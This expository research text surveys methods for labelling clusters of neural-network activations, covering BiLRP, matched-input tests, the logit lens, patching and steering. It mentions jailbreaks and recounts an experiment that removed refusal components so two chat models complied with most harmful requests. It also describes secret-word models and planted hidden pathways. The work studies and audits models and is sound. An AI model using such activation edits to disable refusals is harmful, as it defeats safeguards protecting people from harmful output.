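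Researchers first compared nonlocality with a test that inserts the words most associated with a latent into unrelated text. Some latents responded strongly to the words alone, while others hardly responded. When one latent was drawn at random from each group, the one that hardly responded had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average difference between the groups was only 0.3 to 0.5 bits. The researchers also measured how well 96 latents kept their activation when a language model paraphrased the text, and found a correlation with nonlocality of just 0.27. Nonlocality can help decide which clusters to test first, but it is too weak an indicator to establish whether any one label is right.

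Nonlocality measures the amount of context a cluster uses, which is different from meaning. A cluster that tracks the length of a passage, a surface feature, could draw on every token in it. Latents with similar labels can also differ in how much context they use. Lin and colleagues describe two latents labelled "beauty", one active on the word itself and one on descriptions of beautiful scenes. In their data, latents with very similar descriptions were spread over most of the nonlocality scale.

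Their most striking case concerns jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text to get past a model's safeguards. An earlier method had picked out 25 latents whose values on a harmful request changed sharply when the request was wrapped. Of these, 21 marked the beginning of a text, though "harmful request" would have been a natural label. They were active almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped request, where there is no earlier text to draw on, so their nonlocality was zero.

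### Logos, annotations and people in photographs

The decisive feature in a photograph may be in a corner that the reader ignores. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied image encoders that treat two pictures as similar for the wrong reason. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people around it.

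To find the reason for a similarity, they used BiLRP, a method from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one number from a network's output and passes it backwards through the layers. At each step, a neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until every part of the input has a share. BiLRP does this for each coordinate of both activations and multiplies the shares:

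R(i, j) = Σₖ rₖ(i) × r′ₖ(j)

Here rₖ(i) is the share of coordinate k that comes from part i of the first image, and r′ₖ(j) is the share that comes from part j of the second. If each image's shares add up to its activations, the values of R add up to the dot product of the two images' activation vectors.

Suppose two photographs each show a truck and a logo. The first has the activation (2, 4), of which the truck contributes (2, 1) and the logo (0, 3). The second has (1, 3), of which the truck contributes (1, 0) and the logo (0, 3). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14, and BiLRP splits it like this:

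| | Truck in second photo | Logo in second photo |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in first photo | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Logo in first photo | 0 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 |

The pair of logos accounts for 9 of the 14, so "trucks" would be a poor explanation of why the photographs are close.

The same idea works for a cluster centre c, and is simpler because the centre is fixed. The dot product of an activation with c is Σₖ cₖaₖ, so for each part i of the image, one can multiply each rₖ(i) by cₖ and sum over k. Centring the activations only adds a constant that isn't attributed to any part.

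*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* tested BiLRP on a network that counts matches between two six-digit sequences, where the correct explanation is known, and BiLRP's explanations were closer to it than those of three simpler methods. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applies BiLRP to text, using pairs of tokens in place of image parts. For a large network, nobody knows the correct explanation, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that the underlying method approximates the network's computations as linear around the given input. A BiLRP result is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by editing the images.

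Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients to text-like annotations on the images. A classifier trained on the same activations had an accuracy of 88.6% on test images, with the two classes weighted equally. It made no mistakes on X-rays from one uniform hospital collection, all from patients without COVID-19. On a more varied collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it. One would expect these results from a classifier that relies on annotations, but the 40% is based on only 25 images, and the two collections differ in other ways.

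They then tested three general encoders, along with one trained on class labels. BiLRP showed that CLIP, the caption-matching network, relied on a logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn to recognise differently cropped versions of the same photograph, relied on the truck itself. On photographs of people holding fish, CLIP relied mostly on faces and the other two on bodies. To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on each encoder's activations and changed the test images:

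| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish with people, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is strong because the photographs in the two columns differ only in the logo. With the logo, CLIP misclassified 18 more of the 400, and over half of all its errors were other trucks mistaken for garbage trucks. For the other encoders that share was under 15%. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the five parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. In their plots, CLIP's activations for trucks with and without the logo formed separate groups, so k-means could well have found a "logo" cluster that a reader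 could have called "trucks".

The fish result is less clear. The last column uses only photographs with people, and it gives the species more equal weight so that a person in the picture no longer helps predict the species. This reweighting also changes how much the difficult species count. The encoder trained on class labels, which BiLRP showed to focus on the fish, also lost 2.0 points. CLIP lost 2.7 and SimCLR 3.6, which isn't much more. Only BarlowTwins had a much larger loss, of 7.5 points.

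Clusters can also form directly around backgrounds and shapes. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a network only to remove noise from photographs, then ran k-means on activations from its middle layers. One cluster contained various round objects, another athletes or dogs on grass, and a third sea creatures against blue. The clusters grouped dogs by pose instead of breed, and cars by the direction they faced instead of make. Even when k-means started from the averages of the photographs' official categories, it moved away from them towards groups like these.

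Labels like "round objects" and "cars facing left" are to be expected from a network trained to remove noise, because that task doesn't require identifying objects. The cluster of sea creatures is still ambiguous, since it could be based on the animals or on their blue backgrounds. To label it, one would need to know which clusters the network assigns to a crab on sand and a kite in a blue sky.

### Tracing an assignment to parts of the input

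A dot product with one centre doesn't fully explain why an input belongs to a cluster, because k-means compares it with every centre. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, found a way to trace the comparison itself. For an activation a, the centre μ_c of its cluster and a rival centre μ_k,

‖a − μ_k‖² − ‖a − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · a + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

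The left-hand side says how much closer a is to its own centre than to the rival. On the right, the squared terms in a have cancelled, which leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates of a plus a constant. That is exactly what one layer of a neural network computes. A final layer picks out the smallest of these differences, which belongs to the closest rival. K-means thus becomes two extra layers on top of the encoder, and LRP can trace their output back to pixels or words. (To make this work smoothly, they use a softened version of the minimum.)

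In the example with four words, *lake* has the activation (4, 2). Its own centre is (4, 1) and the rival centre is (0.5, 3.5), so the squared distances are 1 and 14.5, a difference of 13.5. The first coordinate accounts for 3.5² − 0² = 12.25 of this difference, and the second for 1.5² − 1² = 1.25. *Lake* is therefore in its cluster almost entirely because of the first coordinate, and the next step would be to find which parts of the text made that coordinate large. Whatever the two clusters share cancels out, so the method is especially useful for choosing between a broad label and a narrow one.

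In one test, the researchers clustered messages from 20 newsgroups, using the average of each message's word vectors. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%. But when they traced two messages from different newsgroups in the same cluster, the important words included "evidence", "court" and "warrant". The cluster had a sensible legal theme that the newsgroup names didn't capture. Two messages are only an illustration, though. The encoder also gave every word one fixed vector, so "evidence" would have counted the same in a message about physics.

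They also clustered activations within single photographs at several layers of VGG-16, an image classifier. At layer 17, the clusters corresponded to edges at particular angles, colours and textures, while at layer 31 they corresponded to things such as a streetcar, traffic signs and a group of dogs. This resembles the shift from form to meaning in BERT.

Tracing shows which part of an input matters, but not which feature of that part. If the important part is a face, the cluster could depend on the person, the expression or the skin colour, and finding out which requires changing the input.

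### Testing with matched inputs

Suppose a reader has labelled a k-means cluster of sentences "cold weather", and most of the sentences nearest its centre contain the word "cold". Four tests can help show whether the cluster reflects the word or the meaning, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. In each test, the researcher prepares new sentences in the same way as the originals and checks which centre is nearest to each one.

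"She gave him a cold reply" and "he has caught a cold" contain the word "cold" but aren't about the weather. If such sentences join the cluster as often as sentences about frost and snow do, the cold-weather label is wrong.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a large test of this kind on SAE latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. It took the 100 best candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset and inserted each latent's favourite words into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. The test measured the response by Cohen's d, the rise in average activation divided by the typical spread:

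d = (mean with words inserted − mean without) / standard deviation

A latent counted as at least weakly driven by words if d reached 0.2, which is a low threshold. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random passage with the words has a higher value than a random one without them only 56% of the time. At 0.8, the threshold for "token-driven", this rises to 71%. Each latent was also classified by its strongest response to several ways of inserting the words, which raises the share counted as driven by words. Words clearly influence many of these latents, but the upper figure of 90% doesn't mean that words explain them completely.

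To test whether a cluster reflects meaning rather than wording, a researcher can express the same meaning in other words. For example, "The pond froze overnight" is about cold weather but doesn't use the word "cold". A language model can write many such paraphrases, which should be about as long as the originals. If the cluster consists of single words in context, the researcher should replace the marked word with a synonym and check the activation at the synonym.

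Scrambling the original sentence gives a useful comparison, because it keeps the words but destroys most of the meaning. Lin and colleagues use both versions, and for each one compute the share of the original response that remains:

retention = (new value − value for unrelated text) / (original value − value for unrelated text)

For a cluster, the value can be an input's cosine similarity to the centre. Suppose this is 0.60 for the original sentence, 0.50 for the paraphrase, 0.25 for the scrambled sentence and 0.10 for unrelated text. The original is 0.50 above the unrelated text. The paraphrase is 0.40 above it, so it retains 0.40/0.50 = 80%, and the scrambled sentence retains 0.15/0.50 = 30%. Lin and colleagues subtract the median retention of the scrambled texts from that of the paraphrases. A positive difference suggests that the cluster responds more to meaning, and a negative one that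 it responds more to the words.

If the suspected artefact is something other than a word, such as a logo, a background or an order number, one can test it by removing it from inputs in the cluster and adding it to inputs outside. One should do both, since an artefact may be enough to bring an input into the cluster without being necessary, or the reverse. Covering the logo on photographs in the cluster shows whether they stay there without it, and pasting it onto other photographs shows whether it can bring them in. An edit can also change an activation because the result looks odd, so each edit needs a control of similar size, such as covering an empty corner of the photograph or deleting a different number from the message.

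**A classifier using only surface features.** The first three tests require someone to suspect a particular feature, but a simple classifier can search for one. It uses properties such as length, punctuation, capital letters, position, source and the presence of particular words to predict which inputs belong to the cluster. The researcher then compares its precision and recall with those of the label on the same new inputs. If the classifier does as well as the label using only length and punctuation, there is little evidence for the label.

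If a classifier that only counts words can predict which inputs belong to a cluster, the result is harder to interpret, because words also indicate meaning. Such a classifier would recognise most cricket reports, and in Rumbelow's experiment one detected named concepts nearly as well as the best cluster means. Inputs on which the classifier and the label disagree are the informative ones. If cluster membership usually matches the classifier's prediction on those inputs, the surface feature is the better label.

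### Reading a table of membership rates

The first two tests fit into one table. Suppose the researcher collects 200 sentences of each of four kinds, similar in length and source, and finds that these shares of them belong to the "cold weather" cluster:

| | About cold weather | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "cold" | 62% | 48% |
| Doesn't contain "cold" | 9% | 1% |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the word. It raises membership by 62 − 9 = 53 percentage points among sentences about cold weather and by 48 − 1 = 47 among the others. Comparing the columns gives the effect of the meaning, which is 62 − 48 = 14 points with the word and 9 − 1 = 8 points without it. On average, the word raises membership by 50 points and the meaning by 11.

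The effect of meaning is small but probably real. With 200 sentences in each group, the standard error of the 14-point difference is about 5 points, so the difference is nearly three standard errors. With 50 sentences in each group, the same difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the researcher couldn't rule out that the word alone explained the result.

If both figures on the left of the table were high and both on the right low, "cold weather" would be the correct label. If only the top left figure were high, an input would need both the word and the meaning to belong to the cluster, and the label should be "the word 'cold' used about the weather".

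The table also shows how the reader went wrong. Suppose that four out of five sentences with "cold" in the original dataset are about the weather. Of every 100 such sentences, the cluster would contain 80 × 0.62 = 49.6 that are about the weather and 20 × 0.48 = 9.6 that are not. About 84% of the members containing the word would then be about cold weather, so a random sample of them would seem to support the label. But the figure would be 80% even if membership didn't depend on the word's meaning. A better entry would be: "Sentences containing 'cold', somewhat more often when it refers to the weather; includes 9% of tested cold-weather sentences without the word."

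## Checking whether the network uses what the label names

The tests so far concern which inputs enter a cluster, but the rest of the network may respond to a different property of those inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues describe a language model feature that is active mostly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who read only the inputs would label the feature "business competition" and miss this effect.

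A researcher can examine how a cluster relates to the model's output by passing its centre through the output layer, replacing a real activation with the centre, or scoring such replacements for hundreds of centres.

### Reading a centre through the output layer

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between. For a cluster centre c, it computes

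logits = W_U LN(c)

Here W_U is the matrix of stored vectors and LN is the model's final rescaling step. The procedure has three steps:

1. Reverse any standardising or whitening, because W_U works on the original coordinates, but leave the dataset average subtracted.
2. Compute the logits and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
3. Do the same for the other centres, and ignore tokens that score highly for most of them.

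Subtracting the average matters because the average activation itself raises the logits of some tokens. In the example with *river*, *lake*, *loan* and *tax*, the "water" centre is (4, 1) and the average of the four activations is (2.25, 2.25), so the centred centre is (1.75, −1.25). Suppose the output layer stores (1, −1) for *boat* and (1, 1) for *bank*. If we leave out the rescaling, the original centre gives *boat* a logit of 3 and *bank* a logit of 5. The average contributes 4.5 to the logit for *bank* and nothing to the logit for *boat*, so the centred centre gives *boat* 3 and *bank* 0.5.

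### Finding a secret word

Researchers rarely know in advance what a centre should mean. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models whose activations should contain a secret word that the researchers knew. Each model was a copy of Gemma 2 9B, trained to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about the word but never writes it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

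Rumbelow tested 21 such models. From each, she collected layer-32 activations over 500 games, using only the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, and clustered them around exemplars. She then ran the original Gemma on the same text and looked for new regions, meaning those that contained activations from the trained copy but none from the original. To interpret a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding vector and the region's mean, a method similar to the logit lens. The marked tokens in a list of nearest inputs would have been useless because they were always the same two formatting tokens.

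| Best new region | Models |
|---|---|
| The secret word ranks first | 12 |
| The secret word ranks second to fourth | 5 |
| Only related words rank highly (*book*, *song*) | 2 |
| Nothing related ranks highly (*rock*, *salt*) | 2 |

In 19 of the 21 models, a new region gave the secret word or words related to it. Most of this result is strong because the correct answer was known, even though Rumbelow chose the best region after looking for the word. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so if a model had 50 new regions and the top four tokens of each were random, the secret word would be among those 200 tokens less than once in 1,000 models.

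The evidence for *book* and *song* is weaker. *Book* ranked 19th and *song* 58th, and Rumbelow counted them because words such as "novels" and "musicians" ranked highly. A reader who knows the secret can easily find something related to it in the list. If one token in 200 would seem related, a set of 200 random tokens would include at least one 63% of the time. A fairer test would be to have someone match the lists to the 21 words without knowing which word belongs to which model.

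Choosing the region without knowing the secret is also harder. Rumbelow took the two regions that gained the most activations compared with the original model. In 13 of the 21 models, one of them had the secret word among its top four tokens. She also gave tokens from the top region to another language model trying to guess the word. The tokens helped with *gold*, *smile* and *moon*, but hurt with *chair*, where they were words like "Sure" and "OK", and with *flag*, where the guesser often answered "banner".

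The secret words could be found without clusters. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the source of Rumbelow's 21 models, Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens directly to the activations in each response. For 75% of their models, the secret word was among the top five tokens in at least one of ten responses. A separate language model that read only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. Cywiński and colleagues also warn that each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, which may not resemble how secrets arise in more complex training.

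Whether the reading works can depend on the layer. The word *gold* ranked first or second at layers 28, 32 and 36, but below 89,000th at layer 40. A successful reading shows only that the centre contains information about the word. Rumbelow didn't change any activations in this test, so the test can't show that the model used those regions to write its hints.

### What output descriptions add

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways to describe neurons and SAE latents. The first used the inputs that activate them most, the second used the logit lens, and the third amplified them on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. A language model then turned each resulting list into a description.

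One study tested descriptions against the model's output by generating text while amplifying the described feature, and then while amplifying each of two random features. A judge then chose which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from one group of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on inputs, 57% with those from the logit lens, and 55% with those from amplification. Descriptions based on inputs were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature, and combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also scores descriptions on both inputs and outputs.

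Descriptions of what activates a latent often differ from descriptions of its effect on the output, even when both are good. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and logit-lens descriptions for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

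For a cluster centre, the tokens it promotes may be those that usually come next. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centres of their mixture models and listed the tokens that became more likely:

| What the region's inputs share | Some tokens promoted by its centre |
|---|---|
| Film genres | thriller, horror, sitcom |
| The word "National" | Association, Institute, Museum |
| The word "developing" | methodologies, rapidly, scalable |

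The output list for film genres has the same theme as the inputs. The other two lists contain words that might follow the word in the label, so they are consistent with the label even though they look nothing like it.

Layer depth affects this too. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, the logit lens often gave the tokens that activated a latent, but amplifying the latent hardly made the model write them. In the last third, amplification often promoted the tokens from the logit lens, but those tokens no longer matched the latent's inputs. Few latents scored well on both the input match and the output effect, and those in the middle layers tended to score poorly on both. An uninformative output list from an early or middle layer is therefore weak evidence against a label.

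Output lists can also help researchers find inputs that the dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used promoted and suppressed tokens to write prompts for latents that had never been active in the reference data. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in one group of SAEs and 9% in another. Researchers could use the tokens promoted by a cluster centre in the same way, to find new inputs that might belong to the cluster. But the method can describe only what the vocabulary can express, so it would probably fail for a cluster based on position in the text.

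### Replacing an activation with the centre

A patch is a replacement of one activation while the network is running. In the 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenter replaced the layer-20 activation a of a prompt's last token with

a′ = m + ‖a − m‖ × c/‖c‖

Here m is the dataset average and c is the cluster centre minus m. To get the new vector, we move from the average towards the cluster centre by the original activation's distance from the average. Keeping this distance the same means that a change in it can't cause the effect.

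One cluster consisted mostly of the token "org" in Java import paths. The experimenter patched its centre into a prompt that ended in "import java". Without the patch, the model continued with a class from the "java" library. With it, the model wrote ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which makes sense after "org" but not after "java". In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was", and the centre came from a cluster of full stops that end sentences. The model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

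In both cases, the model continued as though the last token had been a typical member of the cluster. Similarly, when Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a latent that was active on "primary", Gemma repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

These two examples show that a centre can override the last word of a prompt, but the experimenter reported no success rate, so they could be typical of the 2,048 clusters or among the few that worked. Choosing clusters at random, writing down the expected change for each before patching, and counting how often that change occurs across many prompts would show which.

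### Controls for a patch

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what other vectors would do in the same position. Suppose a researcher patches 200 prompts that stop mid-sentence, always keeping the original distance from the average, and gets these results:

| Inserted vector | Reason to include it | Next word has a capital letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | The normal rate | 4% |
| Full-stop centre | The patch under test | 86% |
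| Random member of the full-stop cluster | Whether averaging loses anything | 90% |
| Comma centre | Whether any cluster centre works | 6% |
| Question-mark centre | Whether a close neighbour also works | 83% |
| Random vector of equal length | Whether any disturbance works | 9% |

The "full stop" centre has an effect that the random vector and the comma centre lack, and it works nearly as well as a real activation. But the question-mark centre has almost the same effect, so the result supports the label "end of a sentence" as strongly as "full stop".

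The network may ignore most random directions, so the random vector may be a weak control. The difference between two randomly chosen activations, scaled to the right length, is a stricter one.

Rumbelow used controls like these in an experiment on refusals. She clustered harmful and harmless requests and found regions that contained only one kind. At layer 14 of two chat models, she removed the component of each activation that lay along the means of the harmful regions and replaced it with the corresponding component of the average harmless mean. Neither model had complied with any of 32 harmful requests before the change, but afterwards Gemma-2-2B-it complied with 28 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 29. When she instead removed components along harmless means or random directions, neither model complied with any. Removing the harmful component without a replacement had no effect on Gemma's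 compliance rate and raised Llama's to 34%. She matched the number of random directions but not how much of the activation they removed, which makes them a weaker control.

The change worked poorly at the layers where the clusters separated harmful from harmless requests most cleanly. Gemma complied with 22% of requests when the change was made at layer 18, and Llama complied with 16% when it was made at layer 17. A cluster with an excellent label may therefore be a poor place to change the network's behaviour.

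A patch can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often create activations unlike any that the network produces naturally, and a cluster mean may be one of these. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they left normal behaviour unchanged. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify interventions that had succeeded only because of them. An intervention's distance from natural activations was a poor predictor of whether it relied on a hidden pathway. On a task about pronouns, the interventions that did so tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

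In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons behaving in ways not seen in natural runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on a grammar task, but those interventions had been trained to change the answer. K-means centres aren't optimised for that, so they are probably less likely to rely on unnatural behaviour. It is still worth repeating a successful patch with later neurons held within their natural range, to check that the effect remains. Liu and Chen found this test reliable when individual neurons left that range, but often unreliable when only their combination was unnatural.

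### Steering with hundreds of centres

Shafran and colleagues tested centres on a larger scale. They moved an activation x part of the way towards a centre μ:

f(x) = (1 − α)x + αμ

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 the centre replaces the activation. They sampled 250 centres at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had the models continue the phrase "I think that" at a range of strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the centre's label. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero. Each centre received the score from its best strength.

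This tests the labels as well as the centres, because a language model wrote the labels from input contexts. The median score for centres was roughly twice that for SAE latents on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. In most settings, centres also did better than directions computed from labelled examples. They did worse than ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for each concept, and worse than naming the concept in the prompt. Using more clusters did not consistently improve the scores.

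The centres' lead came from the concept score, since their text was slightly less fluent on average. The absolute scores may also be low. A smaller test compared moving towards a centre with adding the centre. Even with the better method for each, centres and SAE latents both averaged below 0.25 out of 2, and the centres led by only about 1.5 standard errors.

Choosing the SAE latents at random also put them at a disadvantage. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents that hardly promoted their own logit-lens tokens, the average steering score on another benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The same filter might improve the results for centres, but nobody seems to have tried it.

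The scores don't show that each label is the best one for its centre. If a centre makes the model write about horror films, a judge might score the labels "horror films", "film genres" and "entertainment" all highly. Scoring the same text against labels from neighbouring clusters would show how much the exact wording matters.

### Locating information in the centres

The other benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular piece of information in the activations and change it. Three tasks concern the continent, language or country that a model associates with a place, and a fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B, with directions trained for each task as a supervised comparison:

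| Information | SAE | Mixture model | Mixture centres only | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of the answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The mixture models also beat SAEs on all four tasks in Llama. The centres alone did as well as the full mixture model for facts about places, but failed for the position of the answer. Information about position must therefore lie mostly in how activations vary within a cluster, which no label for a centre could describe.

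Centres were enough for facts about places, but those tasks didn't require clusters. Shafran and colleagues matched the mixture model on them with a single factor analyser, which has one centre for the whole dataset and therefore no clusters. The single analyser reached only 35% on the position of the answer, so that task did require clusters, but it also needed more than their centres. The mixture models were also specialised, since they were trained on the benchmark's own training data with at most 250 clusters. Clusters from general text might do worse.

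### Separating two labels with a patch

A successful patch is evidence that a centre influences the output, but that influence may be consistent with several labels. In the Java example, the cluster's label could be "'org' in Java imports" or just "the word 'org'". The prompt already contained a Java import, so the model could have taken the word from the centre and the programming language from the prompt.

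Many different vectors can also pass the same patching test. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if later layers ignore some direction, adding that direction to a vector leaves the output unchanged. Their experiments are weaker support than this argument, because most of them added random vectors of length 1, which may be too short to affect the output much.

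To separate the two labels for the "org" cluster, one needs prompts that give no hint of Java:

1. Write 200 ordinary sentence openings without code or web addresses.
2. At the last token of each, insert the cluster's centre, then the activation of an "org" from a Java import, then that of an "org" from a web address. Keep all three at the same distance from the average.
3. Generate a short continuation each time, and count how many contain a Java package name such as "junit" or "jboss".

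Suppose the Java activations produce package names in 64% of continuations and the web activations in 6%. If the centre produces them in about 60%, it carries information about Java that the network can use, which supports the narrower label. If it produces them in about 8%, "the word 'org'" describes its effect better. If the Java and web activations give similar results, these prompts can't show which label is better.

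The reverse patch tests whether the network needs that information. The researcher takes real Java imports that end in "org" and replaces the last activation with one from a web address. If the network then rarely predicts package names, it was relying on the Java information in the original activation. If it still often predicts them, it can get the same information from the earlier words of the import. In that case, the narrower label would still describe the cluster's members and what its centre can do, but the network wouldn't depend on the cluster to continue a Java import correctly.
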